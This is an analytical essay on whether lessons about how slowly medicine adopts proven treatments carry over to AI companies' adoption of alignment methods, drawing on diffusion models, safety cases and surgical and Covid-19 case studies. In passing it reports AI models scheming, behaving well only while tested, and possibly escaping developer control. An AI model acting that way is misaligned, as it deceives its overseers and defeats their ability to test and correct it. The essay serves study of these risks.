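# Where the comparison between medical practice and AI labs fails: adoption of new treatments and of alignment methods

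## What is being compared, and how to test the comparison

Alignment researchers try to make AI models behave as their developers intend, and to find out whether they do. Their methods include training procedures, audits and monitors, but a method reduces risk only when a company that builds or runs a capable model uses it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) describes a gap between the state of the art and the state of practice, and states that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents. It calls the science comparatively mature for child safety and image-based abuse, where the obstacles to protection are poor standardisation, limited adoption, and the ease with which people strip safeguards out of a model.

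Forecasts of how soon developers will adopt a new alignment method can draw on only a few years of history. Medicine has decades of it, and a discipline that studies why proven treatments go unused. When Eccles and Mittman (2006) launched that discipline's journal, they wrote in *Welcome to Implementation Science* that research "cannot change outcomes unless health services and healthcare professionals adopt the findings". The same is true of alignment research and AI developers, which makes the comparison attractive. But medicine's best-known number, seventeen years from research to practice, would put a method published in 2026 into products in 2043, and few people who follow AI would believe that. It is harder to say which part of the medical experience doesn't apply to AI, and whether any of it does.

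### From finding to use, in medicine and in AI

A new drug begins as a laboratory finding, and a funder decides whether the researchers get the money to pursue it. An ethics committee has to agree before anyone gives the drug to a person. *Classifying publications from the clinical and translational science award program* sets out the usual labels for these stages: T0 for basic research, T1 for proof-of-concept studies and the first (phase 1) trials in people, and T2 for the larger phase 2 and 3 trials. A sponsor, often a drug company, decides at each phase whether to pay for the next. A regulator then decides whether to approve the drug for sale, a panel of specialists decides whether to recommend it in a guideline, a clinician whether to prescribe it, and the patient whether to take it.

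Each step takes time. One study collected in *The answer is 17 years, what is the question* (Morris, Wooding and Grant, 2011) put the time from clinical testing to marketing approval in the United States at about 7.5 years. Another found that papers cited in British guidelines were typically eight years old, with a range from zero to 49. Morris and her colleagues concede that the straight line is a simplification. A surgical technique or a hand-washing rule, for instance, needs no drug approval.

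An alignment method also begins as a finding. A researcher at a company, a university or a non-profit notices, for example, that a certain kind of training makes a model deceive less. That researcher can usually decide alone to try it on a small model, because small models are cheap and anyone can download one. Testing it on a frontier model requires the agreement of a research lead inside the company that developed the model, because only the developer has the weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and the computing time. If the result holds up, the team in charge of training or of monitoring decides whether to build the method into its pipeline. Senior management then decides whether to release the model, within whatever safety policy the company has published. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an early comparison by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI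 models, covers three such policies. All three contain conditions for halting development or deployment, and a stated intention to explore oversight by boards or third parties.

The largest difference is in how many times a treatment or method passes between organisations. A drug passes from a laboratory to an ethics committee, sponsor, regulator, guideline panel and clinic, any of which can stop it, delay it or never hear of it. An alignment method passes between organisations at most once, when an AI company adopts a method developed elsewhere.

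The drawback of the shorter route is that nobody outside the lab has to check the result. For *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), a coder checked ten alignment papers and found independent verification in none. Zero out of ten is compatible with a true rate of up to 28 percent, so the pilot supports only the claim that independent verification is uncommon.

The route is longer for models whose weights anyone can download, because other companies build the final product. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025), the proceedings of the Columbia Convening, a meeting on AI openness and safety, describes these companies as "often the final link" in putting safety practice into operation.

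### Terms

Several words have a narrower meaning in this field than in ordinary speech.

- An *alignment method* is a technique for making an AI model behave as intended, or for checking that it does. One example is deliberative alignment, which trains a model to reason about written safety rules before it answers. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, cite a result by OpenAI and Apollo Research in which it cut scheming, a model's covert pursuit of aims its developer did not intend, from over 10 percent to under 1 percent.
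- A *frontier developer* is one of the few companies that train the most capable models. OpenAI is one.
- *Adoption* is the decision to use a method, followed by its first real use. A company adopts a monitor on the day the monitor first watches a model that people use, whatever it announced before. The definition in Proctor, Bunger and colleagues (2023), in *Ten years of implementation outcomes research*, is looser, and counts even the intent to use something.
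- *Adoption lag* is the time from first publication to use in practice, with both end points stated. If a developer publishes a training method in March and first uses it in a model released in November, the lag is eight months. The end points matter because, as Morris and colleagues found, medical studies almost never measure the same stretch, and only one of those they reviewed ran all the way to implementation.
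- *Fidelity* is how closely people carry out a method as its designers meant it. A monitor that should read every transcript and reads one in ten has been through adoption and has poor fidelity.
- *Implementation science* is the study of how proven treatments come, or fail to come, into routine care. A typical trial asks whether reminders lead doctors to prescribe a drug, when the drug's effect is already beyond doubt.

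The last term is commonly confused with two other things. The first is the programmer's sense of "implementing" something, which is writing the code for it, as *Artificial Intelligence Implementation in Healthcare* points out. The second is the subject of a growing literature on hospitals that adopt AI tools. In *What is Implementation Science; and Why It Matters*, for example, Fayaz-Bakhsh, Tania and colleagues (2026) ask why radiology departments leave validated imaging software unused. That is a medical adoption problem in which people in medicine make the decisions, and it has little bearing on what AI developers do with alignment methods.

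### Five differences

In medicine, many clinicians across hospitals and practices decide whether to use a treatment. For frontier models, a few people at each of a few companies decide whether to use an alignment method. They can bring a method to all their users at once, and even enthusiastic early users can't get it unless the company adopts it.

Product cycles also differ in length. A drug takes years to get through its trials, while a model generation, the period from one major release to the next, lasts months. It isn't obvious whether short cycles speed up or slow down the adoption of alignment methods, because they give a developer frequent chances to add a method but little time to test it.

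Outcomes may also be harder to observe in alignment than in medicine. A drug trial can count deaths, but the failures that alignment methods should prevent may be rare or hidden. A model with evaluation awareness, the ability to tell a test from real use, may behave well only while it is being tested. Casper and colleagues list evaluation awareness among the tendencies that now make safety testing difficult in practice. They add that developers increasingly use AI to oversee AI, and that human operators struggle to verify this oversight.

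The law differs too: a drug company has to prove its product before selling it, and an alignment method faces no such hurdle.

AI developers also invent many of the methods they adopt, whereas most clinicians prescribe treatments that someone else discovered. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) draws on 1,178 safety and reliability papers from leading AI companies and universities, and reports that the companies' research increasingly concentrates on alignment and testing. A count of papers can't show which methods went into products, but it suggests that these companies don't just adopt other people's discoveries. A team that invents a method in-house can take it directly to the people who train the model, though it may be slow to adopt a rival's method.

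### A test for analogies

We can't test the analogy by counting similarities against differences, because similarities that are irrelevant to a conclusion don't support it, however many there are. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) gives an example from the philosopher Peter Achinstein. Among swans, "has the same colour as" has the same logical properties as "is congruent with" among line segments. Swans of the same colour flock together, but nobody would conclude that congruent line segments do.

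The philosopher Mary Hesse laid out an analogy as a table with two columns, one for the familiar domain and one for the domain in question. Horizontal relations are likenesses across the columns: doctors and AI developers both choose whether to use new methods. Vertical relations run down a single column and connect one feature of medicine with another. Hesse required the vertical relations to be causal. She also required that no essential property or cause in the first column be known to be missing from the second. (Her remaining condition, that the two domains share observable features, has worn less well, since mathematicians and physicists reason by analogy without it.)

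Paul Bartha, who wrote the encyclopedia entry, reduces this to two core conditions. First, the known similarities must be clearly connected, in the familiar domain, to the feature one wants to carry over. Second, there must be reason to think that the same kind of connection could hold in the new domain, with no critical difference to prevent it.

A lesson about adoption transfers from medicine to AI labs only if the mechanism that produces it in medicine is also present in the labs. To apply this rule, one states the medical finding, identifies its cause, and checks whether that cause is present in an AI company and whether anything there counteracts it. For example, microbes live in frozen Antarctic lakes, so simple life may exist, or may once have existed, on Mars. The argument is stronger for the Mars of 3.5 billion years ago than for Mars today, because the planet was warmer then and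 cold hinders life, even though today's colder Mars is more like Antarctica.

The rule is a little stricter than good reasoning requires. Benjamin Franklin predicted in 1749 that metal points would attract lightning because lightning shared twelve other properties with the "electrical fluid" of the laboratory, though he knew of no cause linking those twelve to the thirteenth. A medical regularity that nobody can explain might likewise be worth checking for in AI labs. It isn't worth checking for if its cause is known to be absent there, although it could still hold for some other reason.

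John Norton, another philosopher of science, goes further and rejects general rules for analogy. He holds that every analogical inference rests on local facts about its domain, which someone has to investigate case by case. That seems largely right for AI developers, and the rule above already incorporates most of it. Medicine contributes a set of well-studied causes to look for.

### An example: no time to read

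One familiar medical lesson is that doctors are slow to adopt new treatments because they lack the time to read new papers. Doctors do lack the time. *Drug information resources used by nurse practitioners and collaborating physicians* quotes Alper and colleagues, who estimated that keeping up with the primary care literature would take 627.5 hours a month. According to *Evaluation of the informatician perspective*, American internists reported in 2000 that they read journals for about 4.4 hours a week, which is some 19 hours a month, or about a thirtieth of that estimate. *Awareness, attitudes, barriers, and knowledge about evidence-based medicine among family physicians* reports a Croatian survey in which 80 percent of respondents said they lacked time to find evidence and 79 percent said they lacked time to read and assess it. None of this proves that more reading would speed adoption,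 since a doctor can know about a treatment and still not use it, but we can assume for the sake of argument that it would.

The mechanism then requires both more papers than one person can read and a separate reader behind every decision. If a doctor in Split misses a paper, that doctor's patients go without the treatment, even if a colleague in Zagreb has read it. AI certainly has too many papers, but it lacks the separate readers. A frontier developer needs only one employee to notice a method and persuade the team that runs the pipeline, and a method invented in-house doesn't need to be noticed at all. The lesson from medicine therefore doesn't apply to AI labs, and a forecast should not add years because of it.

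The comparison works better for a related problem, which is that doctors lack the time to act on what they know. *Revisiting the Time Needed to Provide Adult Primary Care* (2022) applied clinical guidelines to hypothetical panels of 2,500 patients. A clinician working alone would need 26.7 hours a day to provide all the recommended care, as I.M. Matters' *Not enough time for primary care clinicians to provide guideline-recommended care* (2022) reported, and one working with a team would need 9.3 hours. Perfect knowledge of the literature would not help. AI companies plainly have the same problem, because an alignment method takes computing time, staff and days before a launch, all of which other projects also need. Just as doctors can delegate to a team, AI companies can hand oversight to AI models, though that oversight is hard to verify.

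### The dispute over safety cases

AI safety researchers have already had a version of this argument about safety cases, a practice borrowed from engineering. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use. Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced the practice in 1965, and other industries followed. Clymer and colleagues and Buhl and colleagues proposed it for frontier AI, both citing its use in those industries, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind have included safety cases in their safety frameworks.

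Feakins and colleagues, who work in safety assurance, object that this record is a reason to use safety cases for AI only if the techniques behind it are adopted too. They argue that an aircraft is safe to fly because engineers made decisions throughout its development that reduced the chance of harm, "not because when planes are tested they do not crash". Safety cases for AI mostly begin once the model is finished, and are based on the developer's failure to find anything wrong with it.

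Other critics had dismissed safety cases outright. Greenblatt held that they have bad "epistemic effects" and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Bowen and colleagues took the military standard to mean that testing can stop once a developer has one compelling case. Feakins and colleagues answer that these complaints apply more to the AI version of safety cases than to the original. In the older industries, people gather evidence from first design to decommissioning, and they criticize a case that merely rubber-stamps a decision as "paper safety".

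The objection is good but should go slightly further. A technique can carry over intact and still fail if the reason it worked before no longer holds. An engineer can calculate how thickening a turbine blade affects the risk of fracture, but a developer often can't calculate how changing the training data affects a model's tendency to deceive. Feakins and colleagues themselves expect many quantitative methods to work poorly for frontier AI, and they note that it lacks the industry standards from which engineers elsewhere derive their safety requirements. Recording and justifying decisions throughout a model's development would probably still be better than a single check at the end. But aviation's safety record is weak evidence for how much it would help, because much of that record depends on engineers' ability to predict the effects of their decisions.

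## What diffusion theory predicts for a million deciders and for five

The number of people who decide is the easiest difference between medicine and AI development to study theoretically, because there is already a theory of how innovations spread through a population. In this theory, adoption follows an S-shaped curve, rising slowly, then steeply, and levelling off once nearly everyone has adopted. Medicine has enough people for such a curve, but only a handful of companies develop frontier AI, according to *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024). It is therefore worth working out which parts of the theory still hold for a group that small.

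### The Bass model

The sociologist Everett Rogers gathered the early research in his book *Diffusion of Innovations* (1962). Langrené, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The dynamics of innovation diffusion*, trace the S-curve to the way he divided adopters into innovators, early adopters, an early majority, a late majority and laggards, with the later groups following the earlier ones. Frank Bass, a marketing scholar, turned the idea into an equation in *A New Product Growth for Model Consumer Durables* (1969) and tested it on sales of eleven products:

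dF/dt = (p + qF)(1 − F)

Here F is the share of the population that has adopted by time t, and 1 − F is the share that hasn't. Each person who hasn't adopted does so at the rate p + qF. *The Bass Model*, a teaching text, calls p the coefficient of external influence and q the coefficient of internal influence. For a new drug, p would cover journal articles and visits from sales representatives, and q the example of colleagues who already prescribe it. At launch F is zero, so only p matters. As F grows, imitation becomes the main cause of new adoptions, which slow when few people are left to persuade.

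With p = 0.01 and q = 0.3 a year, about 1 percent of the population adopts in the first year, 11 percent have adopted after five years, 41 percent after ten, and 94 percent after 20. The time until half have adopted is ln(2 + q/p)/(p + q), or ln(32)/0.31, which is about 11.2 years. Without imitation (q = 0), it would be 69 years. The lecture notes *Product Adoption and Diffusion* give average values of p between 0.0007 and 0.03 and of q between 0.38 and 0.53, with higher q for industrial and medical innovations than for consumer durables. The q in this example is below that range, so adoption here is on the slow side. With q at 0.53, half would adopt within 7.4 years.

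It is hard to tell p from q in real data. *Medical Innovation*, by Coleman, Katz and Menzel, followed the spread of the antibiotic tetracycline among doctors and became a standard example of doctors influencing one another. In *Medical Innovation Revisited*, Van den Bulte and Lilien (2001) examined how companies had marketed the drug and concluded that the original study had mistaken the effect of advertising for the influence of colleagues. At least one later analysis of the same data disagrees. If researchers still argue about this case, nobody should expect to estimate p and q from the behaviour of a few AI companies.

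### Why the curve needs a crowd

Bass's equation treats the number of adopters as a continuous quantity, although in reality it is always a whole number. Fibich, Golan and Schochet (2022), in *Compartmental limit of discrete Bass models on networks*, model each person separately. In any short interval, each person who hasn't adopted does so with a probability proportional to p plus q times the share of the others who have. When everyone can influence everyone else, the average outcome approaches Bass's curve as the number of people, M, grows, and the gap shrinks in proportion to 1/M.

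The gap is negligible for a million people but large for five. With p = 0.01, a population of a million produces its first adopter within about an hour. Five deciders with the same p wait 20 years on average, with a one-in-ten chance of waiting less than about two years and a one-in-ten chance of waiting more than 46. After 11.2 years, when half of the large population has adopted, there is a 57 percent chance that none of the five has. On average, 27 percent of the five have adopted by then. After the first of them adopts, the other four take about ten more years in total. Plotted over time, adoption among the five rises in five steps, and the timing of the first step is largely a matter of chance.

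AI companies must have a p far higher than 0.01, since they employ people to look for new methods and invent many themselves, so these numbers aren't a forecast for them. A higher p would make every step come earlier, but there would still be only five steps, and the date of each would depend on what happened inside one company. Two of Rogers's cases, which Langrené and colleagues retell, show how much that can matter, and no value of p or q would have helped anyone predict how either turned out. Xerox built the first personal computer, the Alto, but it was Apple that realised its commercial potential. Toshiba sold laptops because an engineer, Tetsuya Mizoguchi, persisted when senior management objected.

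### Five developers

Suppose five developers each eventually adopt a method with probability 0.8, independently. The expected share of adopters is 0.8. The standard deviation, which measures how far the actual share typically strays from that, is √(0.8 × 0.2/5), or 0.18. For a million clinicians with the same probability, the standard deviation is 0.0004.

A forecast that 80 percent of the clinicians will adopt is therefore almost certain to be right to within a fraction of a percentage point. For the five developers, 80 percent means that four adopt, which has a probability of only 0.41. The chance that all five adopt is 0.8 to the fifth power, or 0.33, and the chance that three or fewer do is 0.26. A 90 percent chance that all five adopt would require each developer to adopt with probability 0.98.

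The figure of 0.0004 is too low for medicine, though, because clinicians' decisions aren't independent either. Clinicians read the same guidelines and meet the same sales representatives. If the correlation between any two clinicians' decisions were just 0.01, the standard deviation would be 0.04, a hundred times as large. That is still less than a quarter of the standard deviation for five independent developers.

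Independence is even less plausible for the developers. They hire one another's staff, compete for the same customers and answer to some of the same laws. As long as each still has a probability of 0.8, none of this changes the expected share, but it changes nearly everything else:

| How the five decide | Expected share | Standard deviation | All five adopt | None adopts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independently | 0.8 | 0.18 | 0.33 | 0.0003 |
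| A law may bind them all | 0.8 | 0.25 | 0.54 | 0.005 |
| They always decide alike | 0.8 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Exactly one always holds out | 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When researchers move between the five companies, the companies become more likely to make the same decision. A researcher who changes jobs brings knowledge of a method and an opinion of it. Good and bad opinions both spread this way, so job changes raise the chance that all five companies adopt a method and the chance that none does.

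Common rules raise the chance of full adoption most directly. The second row of the table assumes an even chance that a law requires the method, and a 0.6 probability that each developer adopts it if no law passes. Imitation can also lead to rules. In September 2023, Anthropic published the first frontier safety framework, a company's plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks from its models. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, 11 other companies have since adopted similar frameworks, which then served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union.

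The effect of rivalry is harder to predict because it could make the companies' decisions either more or less alike. If a method slows development, a company might skip it because its rivals have adopted it, giving it a chance to get ahead. In the extreme case, one company always holds out and full adoption never happens. In a model by Armstrong and colleagues, the value of arriving first can weaken incentives for safety. In another, by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, splitting the industry among more companies shifts its resources towards speed. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) builds on both models. Competition might instead lead every company to skip the method. The essay *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* takes roughly this view, arguing that companies under competitive pressure don't seem to adopt even well-known safety practices, so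 somebody has to force them.

But rivals also share an interest in avoiding a disaster. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that each choose how fast to develop, while safety research advances at a fixed speed. Whenever the more capable company is ahead of safety research, both face a risk of a disaster that would end their profits. If that risk is low, both race. If it is high, racing is not stable, and the companies can hold back without any agreement or regulator. In between, both outcomes are stable. Two companies that start level with safety research could end up racing, even though both would do at least as well by holding back.

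Neither company in this model chooses whether to use a safety method, so the result applies only loosely to adoption. It does suggest that evenly matched rivals will tend to copy each other's caution or haste, which would put them nearer the third row of the table than the fourth.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) includes a conditional form of imitation, which Bass's model represents as q. The company promises "a significant effort" to match a competitor's safeguard if it has strong evidence that the safeguard is significantly better than its own and that Anthropic could match it at no greater cost than the competitor's. It doesn't promise to delay a release to do so.

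### How the benefits add up

The expected share is a useful forecast only if each adoption does some good regardless of the others. This is usually true in medicine, where a doctor who starts prescribing a better heart drug helps their own patients whatever other doctors prescribe.

The economist Jack Hirshleifer, in *From weakest-link to best-shot* (1983), distinguishes three rules for turning individual efforts into a shared benefit. The benefit may depend on the sum of the efforts (summation), on the smallest effort (weakest link) or on the largest (best shot). Varian, in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, illustrates the rules with a city's defences. The strength of a wall may depend on the builders' total work or on its height at the lowest point, or there may be several walls, of which only the highest matters.

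The choice of rule matters a great deal for the five developers. Under summation, they deliver on average 80 percent of the method's possible benefit. If the method helps only when all five use it, the chance of any benefit is 33 percent. If one adopter is enough, the chance is 99.97 percent.

The rule also changes people's incentives. Hirshleifer found that people are less likely to contribute too little under the weakest-link rule than under summation, and more likely to under the best-shot rule. With the weakest-link rule, nobody can rely on someone else to do the work. He used this to explain why disasters bring out so much unselfish behaviour, since everyone's survival may depend on each person doing their part. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, tested the theory on people who contributed in sequence, and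 the results strongly confirmed it.

Two of Varian's results make this less encouraging for AI than it sounds. First, when people have different benefit-cost ratios for safety, the person with the lowest ratio sets the level for everybody, and each additional person could have a lower one. Second, when people choose at the same time, any level of effort from zero up to some maximum is stable if everyone chooses it. They reliably reach the highest of these levels if they move in turn and can see what the others did, as in the experiments, but AI developers often can't see what the others did.

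Anthropic has changed its policy for a reason of this kind. Earlier versions committed the company to reducing the risk from its own models to an acceptable level, whatever other developers did. The current version separates the measures the company plans to take regardless from more ambitious ones that it recommends to the whole industry but won't promise to follow alone. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while the others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". GovAI's reviewers thought it better, on balance, to be honest about such constraints than to keep commitments the company wouldn't follow in practice.

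### Which AI risks follow which rule

Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues (2025), in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, apply all three rules to AI. They apply the total-effort rule to developing shared testing standards, and the best-shot rule to breakthroughs such as a better way of formally verifying software. They apply the weakest-link rule to unsafe development, which could endanger everyone wherever it happens, much as a disease can start in one country and cross borders. Dividing the risks slightly differently helps in forecasting adoption.

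Harms to a developer's own users follow the summation rule. If a training method stops a model from flattering people or giving them false medical advice, that developer's users benefit even if no other company adopts it. This is the case most like medicine. The main complication is that developers differ in size, so adoption by four out of five might reach nearly all users or little more than half.

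Deliberate misuse is a weakest-link risk, meaning that the level of danger depends on the least careful developer whose model is capable enough to help. Someone who wants help with a biological weapon can try every model and needs only one that will provide it. Safeguards at four companies therefore achieve little if the fifth company has a capable model without them.

I think the weakest-link description mostly doesn't fit accidents, such as a model escaping its developer's control, though people often apply it to them because everyone would suffer the consequences. Nobody seeks out the least careful developer to cause an accident, so the developers' separate risks roughly add up. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer has a 1 percent chance per year of causing a disaster without some method and a 0.1 percent chance with it. If none of the five developers adopts the method, the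 total risk is 4.9 percent a year. If four adopt it, the risk is 1.4 percent, and if all five do, it is 0.5 percent. Four adopters therefore achieve about four fifths of the possible reduction. The weakest-link description becomes accurate only if the holdout is also far more reckless than the others were before they adopted the method.

The best-shot rule applies to inventing methods more than to adopting them. Once one lab has published a way to detect deception, the others can use it without repeating the work. Hirshleifer's result implies that labs will do too little of this research, since each can wait for another to pay for it. But a lab that needs the method for its own models has some reason not to wait.

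### Counting a delay in model generations

A delay in months can also mislead when the product keeps changing. Dividing the adoption lag by the length of a model generation gives a useful second measure.

Suppose a university team publishes a design for a monitor on 1 January. A developer releases a new model every two months, on 1 February, 1 April, 1 June and so on, and first runs the monitor on real users' conversations on 1 July. The lag is six months, or three model generations, and the developer has released three models without the monitor. (Real intervals between releases vary.) Six months is a thirty-fourth of medicine's seventeen years, but the model that gets the monitor may be much more capable than the one the university team tested it on.

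This matters because an alignment method can stop working as models change. If the monitor catches deception reliably for only two generations of models, a developer that takes three generations to adopt it will install it after it has stopped being reliable. Few drugs have this problem, apart from antibiotics, to which bacteria evolve resistance. A heart drug that works in 2026 will probably still work on patients in 2043.

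Frequent model releases have one advantage for methods that developers have to build in during training. A team that just misses the deadline for one model has to wait for the next, which takes two months on a two-month release cycle and a year on an annual one.

The lag in months is still needed alongside the ratio. If the developer in the example released a model every month, the delay would double to six generations, but users would go without the monitor for the same amount of time. Months are the better unit for harms that accumulate with use, and generations are better for risks that grow with capability.

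### Rogers's five attributes

Rogers also asked why some innovations spread faster than others, and named five attributes that matter:

- *Relative advantage* is how much better the innovation is than whatever it replaces. For an alignment method, one has to subtract the alignment tax, which is what the method costs in capability, money, computing time or delay.
- *Compatibility* is how well it fits existing practices, values and needs. A monitor that reads a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers, is useless to a developer whose models don't write any.
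- *Complexity* is how difficult it is to understand and use.
- *Trialability* is whether one can try it on a small scale first, for instance on a small model or on one percent of conversations.
- *Observability* is how easily other people can see the results.

Relative advantage and complexity apply even to a single decider, so they carry over easily to AI companies. Compatibility usually does too, although it sometimes depends on other adopters. Rogers's example of a good idea that failed is the Dvorak keyboard of 1932, which Langrené and colleagues describe as much better to use than the standard QWERTY layout. Any new layout is held back partly because typists have learned the old one and offices have bought it. An alignment method doesn't face this obstacle, because a developer can run a monitor whether or not anyone else does.

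Trialability carries over in part from medicine to AI labs. Any developer can run its own trial, probably more easily than a doctor can. But a doctor who considers a new drug late can also rely on the experience of thousands of colleagues, while the second of five developers to consider a method has only one predecessor, which may not have published anything.

Rogers's adopter categories don't apply to five companies, because he defined innovators as the first 2.5 percent to adopt, and 2.5 percent of five is less than one company.

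Observability affects how an innovation spreads only if other potential adopters are watching. Five companies are enough for that, and they do watch one another, but much of what they would need to see happens inside each company. A company can't easily tell whether a rival's monitor reads every conversation or one in ten. Fudenberg and Koh find that restraint is harder to sustain when companies can hide their capabilities until release, because one can build a larger lead before the other responds. Hidden safeguards cause a similar problem. Anthropic promises to match a competitor's better safeguard only if it has strong evidence that the competitor uses it. Unless developers publish what they do, they could imitate one another less than doctors do, even though there are only five of them.

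## How fast medicine changed when many decided and when few did

If treatments spread slowly in medicine because so many clinicians have to change what they do, then a change that needs thousands of separate decisions should take years, and one that needs a handful should take weeks. The small number of frontier developers would then be a good reason to expect them to adopt alignment methods quickly. This explanation can be checked within medicine, where doctors across a country make some decisions and a single committee makes others.

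| | Slow | Fast |
|---|---|---|
| Many deciders | Feeding tubes for stroke patients in England, from 2005 | Steroids for Covid-19 in British hospitals, 2020 |
| Few deciders | American blood banks and makers of clotting factor facing HIV, 1983–85 | Steroids for Covid-19 in one American hospital group, 2020; rules for monitoring anaesthesia in Harvard's hospitals, 1985 |

There are good examples of medicine changing quickly when many decided and slowly when few did, so the number of deciders can't fully explain the speed of change.

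### Six surgical trials in England

In *Surgical implementation gap*, Schmidtke, Evison and colleagues (2022) checked whether hospitals in England did what publicly funded trials recommended. Among 655 studies in the journal *Health Technology Assessment*, they found nine surgical trials with a clear practical message. They had already examined three of these, which left six.

For each trial, they used the records by which the National Health Service (NHS) pays hospitals to count the relevant procedures in each three-month period, in most cases from 2001 to early 2020. They fitted a straight line to the counts and tested whether the trend broke. If it did, they fitted separate lines before and after the break. They estimated the date of the break instead of assuming it came at publication, so a change could turn out to have started before the trial reported. They counted a trial as implemented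 if practice ended up moving in the direction it supported. Then they showed the graphs to 25 people, including surgeons, general practitioners and some of the trials' authors, and asked what had happened.

Practice followed three of the six trials by this standard, at very different speeds. One trial compared feeding stroke patients through a tube in the nose with feeding them through a tube that enters the stomach from outside. The stomach tube worked no better and had more side effects. The result came out in 2005, but hospitals didn't begin to use fewer stomach tubes until 2013. Patients tended to pull out the nose tubes, and many nurses thought it unethical to restrain them. Staff grew more confident after a 2007 study supported some forms of restraint, and national stroke guidelines recommended nose tubes in 2008.

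Another trial compared two ways to repair aneurysms, dangerous bulges in the main artery of the abdomen. Surgeons can open the abdomen, or they can place a stent inside the artery, which is called endovascular repair. In 2004 the trial's first results showed fewer deaths within 30 days after endovascular repair, and its use started to climb that year. Between 2006 and 2008 its share of operations grew by about 3.3 percentage points a quarter. The trial's 15-year results showed more deaths in the endovascular group from the eighth year on. They were published in 2016, and use of endovascular repair began to fall that year.

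The third trial supported resurfacing the kneecap during a knee replacement, mainly because it was cost-effective. Hospital records show a steep rise in resurfacing from 2015, but for several years around then the NHS paid hospitals extra for operations coded as including it. The National Joint Registry, where entries carried no such payment, shows an increase from 33 percent of operations in 2007 to 39 percent in 2019. That rise is small and began before the trial reported, so it is weak evidence that surgeons were following the trial.

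In the other three cases practice didn't move as the trials suggested:

- Keyhole surgery for acid reflux did better than continued medication, yet the number of operations fell from 2008 onwards, even after a second large trial agreed. Surgeons depend on general practitioners for referrals, and the general practitioners thought that cheap pills worked well enough.
- One trial favoured surgery for varicose veins over conservative treatment. Traditional surgery nonetheless dropped from about 95 percent of procedures to 10 percent, partly because the NHS had made varicose veins a low priority.
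- Another varicose vein trial favoured laser treatment. Hospitals had started switching to lasers before it reported, and then moved on to a radiofrequency treatment that it hadn't tested, after a Danish trial found that treatment better.

The only explanation that recurred was evidence from outside the trial, which interviewees cited in these three cases and in the delayed case of the feeding tubes. They named cost as an obstacle for all three trials that practice didn't follow, but also for one that it did. Schmidtke and colleagues conclude that English elective surgery no longer systematically fails to respond to evidence. The interviews can't quite support that, because the researchers found many of their interviewees through the trials' authors and through one another, and people who explain years later why a trial changed nothing will tend to remember a respectable reason.

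The contrast between stents and feeding tubes is the most telling result on whether the number of people deciding matters. Both changes needed the agreement of staff in hospitals all over England, but the change to stents started at once and the change to nose tubes started eight years late. Stents suited nearly everyone involved. Surgeons saw fewer patients die soon after the operation, patients were in less pain, hospitals freed up beds, manufacturers had a product to sell, and the NHS paid for equipment and training. The nose tube mostly gave nurses more work. In Rogers's terms, the stent had a relative advantage for the people who had to adopt it, while the nose tube had one mainly for the patient.

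### Where seventeen years comes from

The seventeen-year figure averages over differences of this kind. It comes from a 2000 article by Balas and Boren. In *Does the “17-year gap” tell the right story about implementation science?*, Thomson, Zimmermann and Montesanti (2025) examined 135 recent articles that cite that article and found that 77 repeated the number. They then reviewed what Balas and Boren had measured.

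The original article first summarises several earlier studies, whose estimates averaged 17 years but which defined moving evidence into practice differently. It then gives Balas and Boren's own estimate for nine clinical areas. In each, they took a landmark study and looked at how many patients were getting the treatment it supported. Use had grown by an average of 3.2 percentage points a year, and at that rate it takes 15.6 years to reach half of the patients (50 divided by 3.2). Getting the finding into reviews, papers and textbooks took 6.3 of those years, and getting it from there into practice took the other 9.3.

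Two other research teams also arrived at 17 years, but Hanney, Castle-Clarke and colleagues (2015), in *How long does biomedical research take?*, point out that the three estimates cover different, overlapping parts of the process. Thomson and colleagues add that the data predate social media and most of the organisations that now help hospitals adopt research.

Balas and Boren measured the time from the publication of a landmark study to the point when half of patients were getting the treatment. Their figure did not include the time it took to develop the drug, so it can't be scaled down for AI in proportion to AI's shorter product cycles. A developer that switches on a monitor for all its users reaches all of them in a day, without waiting six years for the method to appear in a textbook.

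### One drug in two health systems

On 16 June 2020 the investigators of RECOVERY, a large British trial, announced that dexamethasone reduced deaths among hospital patients with Covid-19. Dexamethasone is a cheap steroid that hospitals already stocked, and it lowered the share of patients who died within 28 days by 2.8 percentage points. Patients on more breathing support benefited more, and those who needed no oxygen may have been harmed by it. British guidelines changed the same day to recommend steroids for everyone on oxygen.

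Närhi, Moonesinghe and colleagues (2022), in *Implementation of corticosteroids in treatment of COVID-19*, tracked steroid use in 237 hospitals before and after the announcement. In the week before it, 27.5 percent of patients on oxygen received a steroid. By January 2021, seven months later, 75 to 80 percent did. Much of the change was immediate. When the researchers fitted one line to the weeks before the announcement and another to the weeks after, the second started 20 percentage points higher, at 49 percent instead of 29. At Balas and Boren's average pace, a 20-point rise would have taken six years.

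These figures are probably a little too high, since some patients will have received steroids for other conditions. Steroid use had also begun to rise slowly before the announcement. Neither problem is large enough to explain the jump.

The doctors all received the same national guidance, but the differences in who got steroids show that they still decided patient by patient. Among patients with moderate or severe illness, 88 percent of those under 50 received a steroid, against 70 percent of those aged 80 or over and 68 percent of those with dementia. Among women of childbearing age, 54 percent of those who were pregnant (84 of 155) received one, against 88 percent of the others. The effect of age remained after the researchers allowed for severity and other illnesses. Doctors may have feared that steroids would make older patients confused, and the guidance on pregnancy was limited and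 kept changing. Närhi and colleagues accept that some of these differences could reflect good clinical judgement, but they also raise the possibility of unequal access to a life-saving drug.

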